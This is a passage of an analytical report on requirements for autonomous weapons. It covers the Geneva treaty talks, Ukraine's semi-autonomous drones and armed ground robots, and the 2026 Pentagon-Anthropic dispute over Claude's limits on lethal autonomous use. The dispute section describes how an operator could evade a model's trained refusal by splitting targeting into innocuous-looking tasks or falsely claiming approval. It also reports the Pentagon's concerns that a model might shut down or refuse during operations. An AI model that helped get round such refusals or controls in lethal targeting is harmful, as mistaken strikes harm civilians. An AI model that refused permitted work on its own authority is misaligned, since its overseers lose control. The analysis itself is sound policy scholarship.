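Nobody has agreed how much time or information makes control meaningful. Governments also use other standards. The United States requires appropriate levels of human judgment, and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The UK's 2024 rules on military AI call for "appropriate human oversight", though British doctrine also uses "meaningful human control". Most EU countries belong to NATO, so they may have to satisfy the EU's wording in a funding application and NATO's wording in an operation.

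The choice between "judgment" and "control" could affect what a commander is allowed to do. Judgment before launch can satisfy the American standard, but it may not be enough if control means being able to intervene at the moment of attack. Türkiye is among the states that reject this stricter reading. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, its delegate says that references to control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

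The EU condition makes officials apply the phrase to actual projects, but it does not settle this dispute. Turek sensibly recommends that officials explain to other governments how they apply the phrase.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

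From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands drafted the elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its exception for countermeasures was much stricter than the EU's. States could keep autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the smallest quantity necessary, and would have to destroy them afterwards.

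The experts adopted their final report in early September 2026. It affirms that complying with the law requires control and human judgment. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on late cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text omits references to ethics and to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, had linked the draft's predictability requirement to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. According to in den Bosch, though, the report still requires that the use and likely effects of a weapon "can be understood", which preserves part of that idea.

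The cuts also removed references to design and development, the stages that the European Defence Fund pays for. An agreement based on this report might therefore restrict how armies use autonomous weapons but not research on them. The EU condition restricts only the funding of their development.

The convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating one (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted negotiators to finish within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

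The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records some of the reasons. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States said the experts needed more time, probably several years, to work out how existing law applies. India also wanted further discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology.

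Other states were more flexible. France was open to negotiations but would accept a weaker mandate if everyone agreed to it. China asked for a mutually acceptable mandate but did not call for a binding treaty. South Korea and Japan emphasised keeping the major powers in the process, since a treaty without them would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Austria replied in effect that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

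The compromise gives the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross also pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed negotiations.

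If a Geneva treaty banned some autonomous weapons, Article 10(6) would bar EU funding for them without amendment, because it already excludes weapons that applicable international law prohibits. But the experts have until late 2028 to finish their work, almost a year after the current European Defence Fund ends.

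## Ukraine's state-funded armed robots

Ukraine is buying armed robots during a war, so it bases its requirements on what works at the front, and a machine may reach combat before anyone has written a full specification for it. The state funds development through grants, buys finished machines centrally, and runs a points system that lets units with proven results choose their own equipment.

### Grants, contracts and points

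The grants come from Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Since 2023 it has put 6.2 billion hryvnias (about $140 million) into Ukrainian projects and awarded more than 1,000 grants, according to Computer Review's *Brave1 Has Already Funded Ukrainian Defence Developments Worth UAH 6.2 Billion*. Delo.ua's *Brave1 Launches New Grants for Ukrainian Defence Tech Developers* reports that new grants range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias and cover 53 priority areas. The largest of these, about $180,000, is smaller than Arkin's grant for the ethical governor.

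Purchases involve much more money. By July 2026 the Ministry of Defence had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots that year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. The great majority carry supplies, according to Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026). Not all of them had arrived, though units had received 2,069 through DOT-Chain Defence, a state marketplace where they pick what they need. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026) gives an earlier count of 1,028 robots for 487 million hryvnias, or about $11,000 each.

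Drone crews can also earn "e-points" for their units by submitting video of a strike. Once officials confirm the strike, the unit can spend the points on drones, ground robots or jammers. In the first four months of 2026, units ordered more than 181,000 items this way, worth 14 billion hryvnias (roughly $320 million), according to Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov in Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). About 95% of drone units take part. By November the National Guard alone had accumulated 1.7 million points, which Ukrinform's *National Guard Has Accumulated Over 1.7 Million Points on Brave1 Market* (2026) values at $195 million, or about $115 per point.

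All these sums and counts are official claims. The video checks probably make the strike figures more reliable than most wartime claims, but the state checks its own videos and has an interest in showing success.

In autumn 2025 the ministry raised the number of points for each Russian soldier killed or seriously wounded. Fedorov said the change had "paid off", and reported more than 35,300 such casualties for March 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). This points system comes close to the explicit request for killing that Singer's claim lacked. However, it rewards the people who operate the machines, and snipers too, so it is better evidence of what Ukraine wants from its soldiers than of how much it wants a machine to decide.

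Units also earn points when ground robots deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. But a pilot who breaks off an attack because the target turns out to be a farmer has no strike to submit, and presumably earns nothing. The confirmed videos also help to train AI models, so the training data may include many attacks that went ahead and few that someone rightly called off.

### What the ministry specifies

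In August 2026 Ukraine's procurement agency announced its first tender for ground robots based on the ministry's own technical specifications. By then, units had used such robots for more than 100,000 missions that year. The robots must cross rough terrain, offer reliable remote control, and send video and data on their condition to the operator. Armed models are for "engaging designated targets", according to Censor.NET's *UGV procurement*, which implies that someone other than the robot designates the targets.

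These terms on force and obedience would have suited the SWORDS robots of 2007. The war has changed price and scale far more than it has changed the terms. Ukraine buys ground robots by the thousand, each for about a twentieth of the price of a SWORDS robot. The war has also changed the order of procurement, with Ukraine letting units choose among competing machines before it wrote a common specification.

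The ministry's public description of the tender doesn't require a robot to survive or return, but the agency is running the tender in private and the full terms may be stricter. Heavy protection would make little sense for an $11,000 robot, since losing one every ten trips costs only $1,100 per trip.

Through two other tenders, the ministry is paying for drones that can cope with jamming. One is for attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the operator keep control where a radio link would fail. The other is for long-range drones that depend less on a link to the operator because they can fly their missions autonomously, as Interfax-Ukraine's *State Logistics Operator announces tenders for GRS, fibre-optic FPV kamikaze, deep-strike UAVs* reports.

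### Attacks that continue after jamming

A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera, but enemy jamming can cut the video just as the drone nears its target. Many drones now have software to complete the flight. The pilot chooses a target and locks the drone onto it while the link still works, and the drone then flies the last few hundred metres by itself, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

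Under the American definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon, and it would also have satisfied the 2012 directive's lost-link rule.

If jamming cuts the link after a drone locks onto its target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Suppose the drone locks onto a truck 400 metres away and flies at 20 metres per second. In the 20 seconds before it reaches the truck, an ambulance could pull up alongside or the driver could get out with his hands raised, and nobody could turn the drone away. The pilot still decides whether to attack, but has to decide earlier and with less information.

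If the drone loses sight of the truck and attacks another one instead, it is no longer semi-autonomous. It could easily lose its target. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

Long-range drones are harder to classify. They navigate by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach and use software to identify military equipment, according to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). If planners have picked a particular radar, the software only finds it, but if they have picked an airfield and left the drone to choose an aircraft, the drone selects the target.

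Ukraine has automated more of the work against incoming drones. An operator selects a Russian Shahed attack drone with one click, and an interceptor flies to it, recognises it and steers into it. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Fedorov says 95% of the process is automated. The remaining 5% includes the choice of target, so the figure does not measure autonomy in the American sense. Because a Shahed has no one on board, the main dangers to people are a misidentified target and falling debris.

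| Weapon | What a person decides | What the machine does | American category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV drone with target lock | Which target to attack | Tracks it and flies the last stretch | Semi-autonomous |
| Interceptor with one-click control | Which incoming drone to attack | Flies to it, recognises it and hits it | Semi-autonomous |
| Long-range drone sent to one identified object | Which object to attack | Navigates, finds the object and hits it | Semi-autonomous |
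| Long-range drone that chooses among objects | Where to send it | Also chooses the target | Autonomous |

Most of the systems Ukraine uses are semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that they typically do not find, select and engage targets independently. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with the National Guard described the present stage as "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles jobs such as tracking and guidance separately.

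### Ground robots with machine guns

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, over four times the January figure, according to the ministry's count, reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs through the strip near the front where aerial drones have made ordinary vehicles too vulnerable, and armed robots do only a small share of the work.

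The best-known example of an armed robot defending a position is a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun. It held a contested intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Drones overhead spotted Russian movement and alerted a remote operator. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called this a "fully robotic" defence, although people watched the approaches and controlled the robot throughout.

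SWORDS had much the same job in Iraq, where its maker asked why the army didn't put the gun on a tripod. Ukraine uses robots because someone would have to carry the tripod to the intersection and stay with the gun, whereas a robot costing $10,000 to $30,000 can drive there.

Brave1 now offers grants for two-legged robots, despite the difficulty of controlling them remotely. In Báo Lâm Đồng's *Ukraine Officially Funds the Development of Humanoid Combat Robots*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the ministry, says remote control is harder on the ground than in the air because hills and buildings interrupt the signal. He adds that a two-legged robot might also fall over when it loses contact.

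Ukraine has so far responded by automating the driving. In a mission reported in November 2026, a ground robot followed a planned route for nearly 20 kilometres without operator input. Soldiers had scanned the route in advance, and the robot used cameras and sensors to avoid obstacles. The soldiers told reporters that this frees the operator to look out for mines and ambushes, and helps if the Starlink connection fails (UA.News, *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, 2026). The American army programmes divided the work the same way.

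Ukraine may be starting to use armed robots in larger attacks. In November, Russian Telegram channels claimed that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots against positions near Lyman and that Russian forces had repelled them, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The channels said two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight were mobile bombs. No independent evidence supports these figures, and the Russians had reason to exaggerate the size of an attack they claimed to have repelled.

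There is no reliable public figure for how often Ukraine loses its ground robots, and mission counts don't show how many failed to return. Soldiers' attitudes are easier to find. A commander with the callsign Scrooge told DW that a damaged supply robot named Dream was an "experienced fighter" with two "wounds", which mechanics could probably repair. He added that it was "just a machine" and that what mattered was that no people died. His unit names and repairs its robots but does not risk soldiers' lives to protect them, which is close to what Singer described.

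### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. Aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives had hit their position. When another robot approached the ruined dugout, the survivors surrendered to avoid being blown up, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). Euromaidan Press's *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that Ukrainian infantry entered only afterwards.

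In the clearest case involving a machine gun, a January 2026 video released by the manufacturer, DevDroid, shows three Russian soldiers, one covered in blood, approaching a Droid TW-7.62 with raised arms. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive* calls the robot "autonomous", but The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* (2026) describes a remote capture, which fits better with how Ukraine uses these guns. DevDroid's research director, Oleg Fedoryshyn, admitted in *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026) that he had not expected the surrender, so the designers probably had not planned for the robot to take prisoners.

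In another case, soldiers surrendered after hearing a machine gun nearby, without realising it was on a robot. An officer of the 131st Reconnaissance Battalion gave this account in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026).

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war and that its occupants had surrendered. He did not name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he meant an attack north of Kharkiv in December 2025, but the Wall Street Journal's account of that attack mentions no surrender, and the Ukrainians who later entered the position found corpses. The July 2025 operation matches his description better, although the brigade had claimed nine months before his statement that it was the first of its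 kind.

These cases give some support to Arkin's argument that a robot can risk holding fire. An operator several kilometres away can let a man walk up to the gun to see whether he is really surrendering. But the operator, not the robot, makes that judgement, and needs a working video link to do so. The accounts also come from the side that took the prisoners. Neither brigades nor manufacturers have much reason to publish footage of someone killed while trying to surrender, so the videos can't show how often operators recognise a surrender in time.

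### Whether a person must approve a strike

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an interception, which would allow a drone to follow a target its pilot has chosen. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a broader ban on AI in that stage, but this can't be literally true, because the ministry itself describes drones that control their own final approach.

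The main reported exception is a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters went to the front in a "Terminator mode". They had no link to an operator and searched for targets by themselves. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the reported result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

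If this account is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons that targeted people. An American programme would have needed senior review or a waiver to field such weapons.

The evidence is thin. It comes from one man who supplies drone technology, speaking two years after the event, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The drones sent back no video. A later flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but would not necessarily show which weapon hit them or what the software had recognised. Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet of killing at an AI's sole discretion, which may be true, but mainly because the earlier evidence was so weak.

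The story is still plausible. Drones can already follow targets without a link to an operator, and Kokhanovskyy was speaking at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, where he was unlikely to invent a breach of his own government's policy. But he described only one test, which would not show that Ukraine uses such weapons routinely. No later attacks are known, and one academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the results must have favoured keeping people involved. That is speculation, since secrecy could also explain the lack of known attacks.

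The policy may loosen, as other officials at the event said the government was discussing changes to the rules with defence companies. Jamming is a military reason to loosen them. If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, target lock cannot help, but a drone with permission to choose its own target can still attack.

### Russian programmes

Much less is known about what Russia requires of its robots. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator, for example to identify the target. That assessment is now well over a year old, and both sides have had strong reasons to automate since then.

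Scrooge told DW that Ukraine's ground robots were advancing faster than Russia's. He is not neutral, but his unit would notice if Russian robots were common on its part of the front. In the air, Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, and manufacturers have begun fitting jammers to attack drones to defeat Ukrainian interceptors, as Euromaidan Press reports. The higher speed gives Ukrainian operators less time to react, and the jammers weaken their link to the interceptor. Both make automating the interceptor more attractive, regardless of how autonomous Russia's own drones are.

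## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, limited which lawful attacks an army may carry out with the model. Companies that make drones and guns do not usually set such limits on their products. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced two court rulings with opposite results.

Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text and can operate other software. It is not a weapon, and its most likely role in an autonomous attack would be as "orchestrator" software directing many drones. The dispute is therefore mainly about obedience and whether a supplier has any say in it.

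### Two limits on Claude

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

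Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on the Pentagon's promise to respect these prohibitions, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

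In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

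Hegseth's memo is direct evidence of what the military wants on obedience, which Singer had to infer. It stops suppliers from ruling out any lawful use, though it contains no request for machines that kill. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, so lawful uses include one that Anthropic had prohibited.

### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security,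 while using the act implies that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws.

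The negotiations continued for at least another day. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the memo justifying the designation, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party". On 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, and makes more sense if the Pentagon mainly wanted its contract term and used the designation as pressure.

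Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide on lawful uses of force. Its reasoning is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws of war that bind American forces, but neither can replace the managers of a private company. On this view, a supplier that can rule out a lawful use has a veto it was never granted. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a court brief on the Pentagon's side.

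The department also argues that it cannot rely on a tool that may refuse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but a commander facing a missile attack may have only a few minutes to respond and cannot spend them waiting for a company's approval.

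The Pentagon has weaker evidence that Claude or Anthropic might fail in an operation. One example comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other example, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the incident differently, as an assertion by Anthropic that an operation would violate its terms. Lin found no sign that the company tried to stop anything,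 and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the use.

The Pentagon says that not buying Claude wouldn't be enough, because its contractors might still build Claude into their products. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that weapons developers make up the department's supply chain, and that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development. The makeup of the supply chain is a good reason to look beyond direct purchases. But his claim about the terms conflicts with RedState, which lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had allowed the military. Michael may have been thinking of the ordinary commercial terms.

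### Anthropic's argument

Language models sometimes produce answers that their trainers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when a model acts with little supervision. Nobody can undo a mistaken strike the way an analyst can correct a mistaken report. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not currently carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He added that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess military operations.

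This is a strong argument, but it has two weaknesses. The court's summary of Amodei's emails includes no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far Claude fell short or how reliable it would have to be. The argument would also stop applying if a later model were reliable enough. Amodei would then have to rely on his other reason, that dropping the limits would betray the purpose for which he and his colleagues founded the company.

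A purpose like that gives a company no authority over an army, but it may be a reason not to sell to one. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him that the department had many to choose from. On Anthropic's view, then, the limits never took a decision away from the elected government, because it could buy a model without them. The Pentagon had also accepted the same limits for about two years and given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

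Both sides regard the technology as unpredictable. At the May hearing, appeals judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and a colleague suggested that this unpredictability could justify the Pentagon's caution about Claude. It could equally justify Anthropic's caution about weapons, because software that might ignore an order to attack might also attack the wrong people.

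The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree mainly about who should judge whether a particular weapon is safe enough. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows the rest of the weapon, its operators and where they will use it. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 could use both kinds of knowledge if the officials consult Anthropic and take its answer seriously.

### Two rulings on two laws

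On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic, which had argued openly about contract terms, did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

The technical evidence counted against the Pentagon too. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its contractors test it first. Michael warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could do the same. She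 left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, applying a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that they made no difference. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards.

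Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas gave most weight to the danger that a model would shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive, finding that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent.

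The majority's reading has some support in the text, since "any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary", but it has no obvious limit. Under that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve gas also manipulates it. The Pentagon could presumably exclude any supplier whose refusals it found inconvenient, as long as a court considered its fears reasonable. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let agencies use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

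Lin's ruling blocks one designation, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A settlement did not look close on 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

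The government has meanwhile found Anthropic's models useful. Freedom Bunker, relaying CNBC, reports that after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used them to support operations in the war with Iran. According to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency has deployed Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software.

### What other suppliers face

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other AI suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. His company competed with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the deal.

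A better test for any supplier's contract is whether it prohibits something the Pentagon could otherwise lawfully do. A clause that bans the use of a model in autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control would mostly bind the Pentagon to its own current rules, which it can change. Anthropic's limit was stricter because it applied even to weapons the Pentagon had approved.

A safety layer built into the software could restrict military use more effectively than a contract clause, provided the Pentagon could not switch it off. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, however, a supplier would be wise to get the Pentagon's written consent before adding such a layer.

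Some people in the industry have sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

Congress passed both supply chain laws years before the Pentagon began using Claude, and neither mentions a supplier that openly restricts its product. The older law requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. Congress could amend the definitions to settle whether open restrictions count as a risk. It could also limit autonomous weapons by law, which would affect every supplier, because a contract that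 allows "any lawful use" rules out only what the law prohibits.

### One request and four kinds of limit

The dispute began over contract terms, but a usage policy, the model's training or its operators' orders can also limit autonomous weapons. Suppose an officer has connected a language model to 30 armed drones above a river crossing. At midnight she tells it to identify enemy soldiers near the crossing and order strikes on them until dawn, without asking anyone for approval.

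If only the **contract** forbids this, the drones still attack, because nothing in the software enforces the promise the Pentagon has broken. The supplier may never find out, and if it does, it can only complain, sue or stop selling. The Pentagon would also have to sign a contract containing the limit, and Hegseth told officials in his memo not to do so.

A **usage policy** is normally the supplier's own document, so it can be written more freely. It becomes binding when a customer accepts it. Anthropic's policy reached the Pentagon through the companies whose platforms carried Claude, so an officer at the front might never have read it. If she ignores the policy, the drones attack, but if she follows it and asks the supplier for an exception, she has to hold them back until it replies, while the enemy crosses the river.

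If the limit is **trained** into the model, the model may refuse, much as robots did in the Navy-funded research on rejecting commands. This works even if nobody has read the contract and the link to headquarters is down. But training is imprecise, so the model might also refuse to plan the evacuation of wounded soldiers from the crossing because the request mentions drones and casualties. The officer could probably also get around a refusal. She could ask the model for a continually updated list of enemy positions, which looks like ordinary intelligence work, and have a simple program send a drone to each one. Or she could falsely claim that a colleague will approve every strike.

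Finally, the **operator's orders** might require a person to approve each attack. The officer would be disobeying her commander, who could punish her, but the model would still carry out her instruction unless the control software also required approval. A commander can adapt this limit to the situation better than a supplier can, but he can also remove it with a single order, and a tired crew can make it useless by approving every attack.

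Anthropic's actual limits on military use were in its usage policy, which Lin found the company had no technical way to enforce. The D.C. Circuit concentrated on limits built in through training, which can stop an attack without anyone's cooperation. Its ruling makes such limits risky for a supplier, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 also discourages them by requiring military AI to respect the chain of command. The Pentagon now wants to prevent its own suppliers, as well as its enemies, from deciding what its machines obey.

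A requirement to allow all lawful uses does not, on its face, rule out a model that refuses unlawful orders, but deciding which orders are unlawful is difficult. Katsas wrote of functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. If the Pentagon believes an order is lawful and the model refuses it, the Pentagon can treat the refusal as a defect, even if a court later decides the order was unlawful. A supplier that wants its model to refuse war crimes would therefore do best to agree with the Pentagon in advance on which orders the model should refuse, and let the military's testers check those cases.

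## Rules for civilian robots and AI, compared with the military requirements

Most robots work in factories, warehouses and homes, under rules written by research councils, standards bodies, companies and parliaments. Few of these rules are binding, and nearly all make some kind of exception for the armed forces.

### The UK principles of robotics

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together technologists, lawyers, artists and social scientists to discuss how to regulate robots. The group drafted five principles, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council put online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The paper rejects Asimov's approach because his laws address the robot, while in real life the people who design, sell and use robots are responsible for what the machines do.

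Under the first principle, nobody should design a robot "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except in the interests of national security. The group accepted that companies would lose some business because of this rule, but considered it essential for public trust in robots.

The exception is broad because the principles do not define national security or require a person to choose a weapon's targets. They would allow a fully autonomous weapon as readily as a remotely controlled one. Sharkey (2017) challenges the exception on ethical, legal and other grounds in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*. The first principle also covers only what a robot is designed for, so an inspection robot that somebody later fits with a rifle does not break it.

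Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the academics worried most about people's eagerness to identify with machines, which companies and governments could exploit by presenting robots as responsible for decisions. The principles therefore make a human legally responsible for every robot, and the group suggested a public register of those people, like the one for cars.

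The group also discussed whether an owner may protect a robot from thieves and vandals, for example with built-in taser shocks. An early draft gave manufacturers and owners the right to build in "self defence", but the group deleted that phrase and concluded that nobody should arm a robot to protect itself. Boden and colleagues point out that this goes further than existing law.

The principles have no legal force. British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates them, but following the guide is voluntary. The principles also mix duties that the law already imposes, such as product safety and privacy, with new ethical demands like the one on self-defence, so a designer cannot easily tell which ones the law requires.

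### Murphy and Woods's laws of responsible robotics

In July 2009, two months after Singer's article, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University proposed three replacements for Asimov's laws:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
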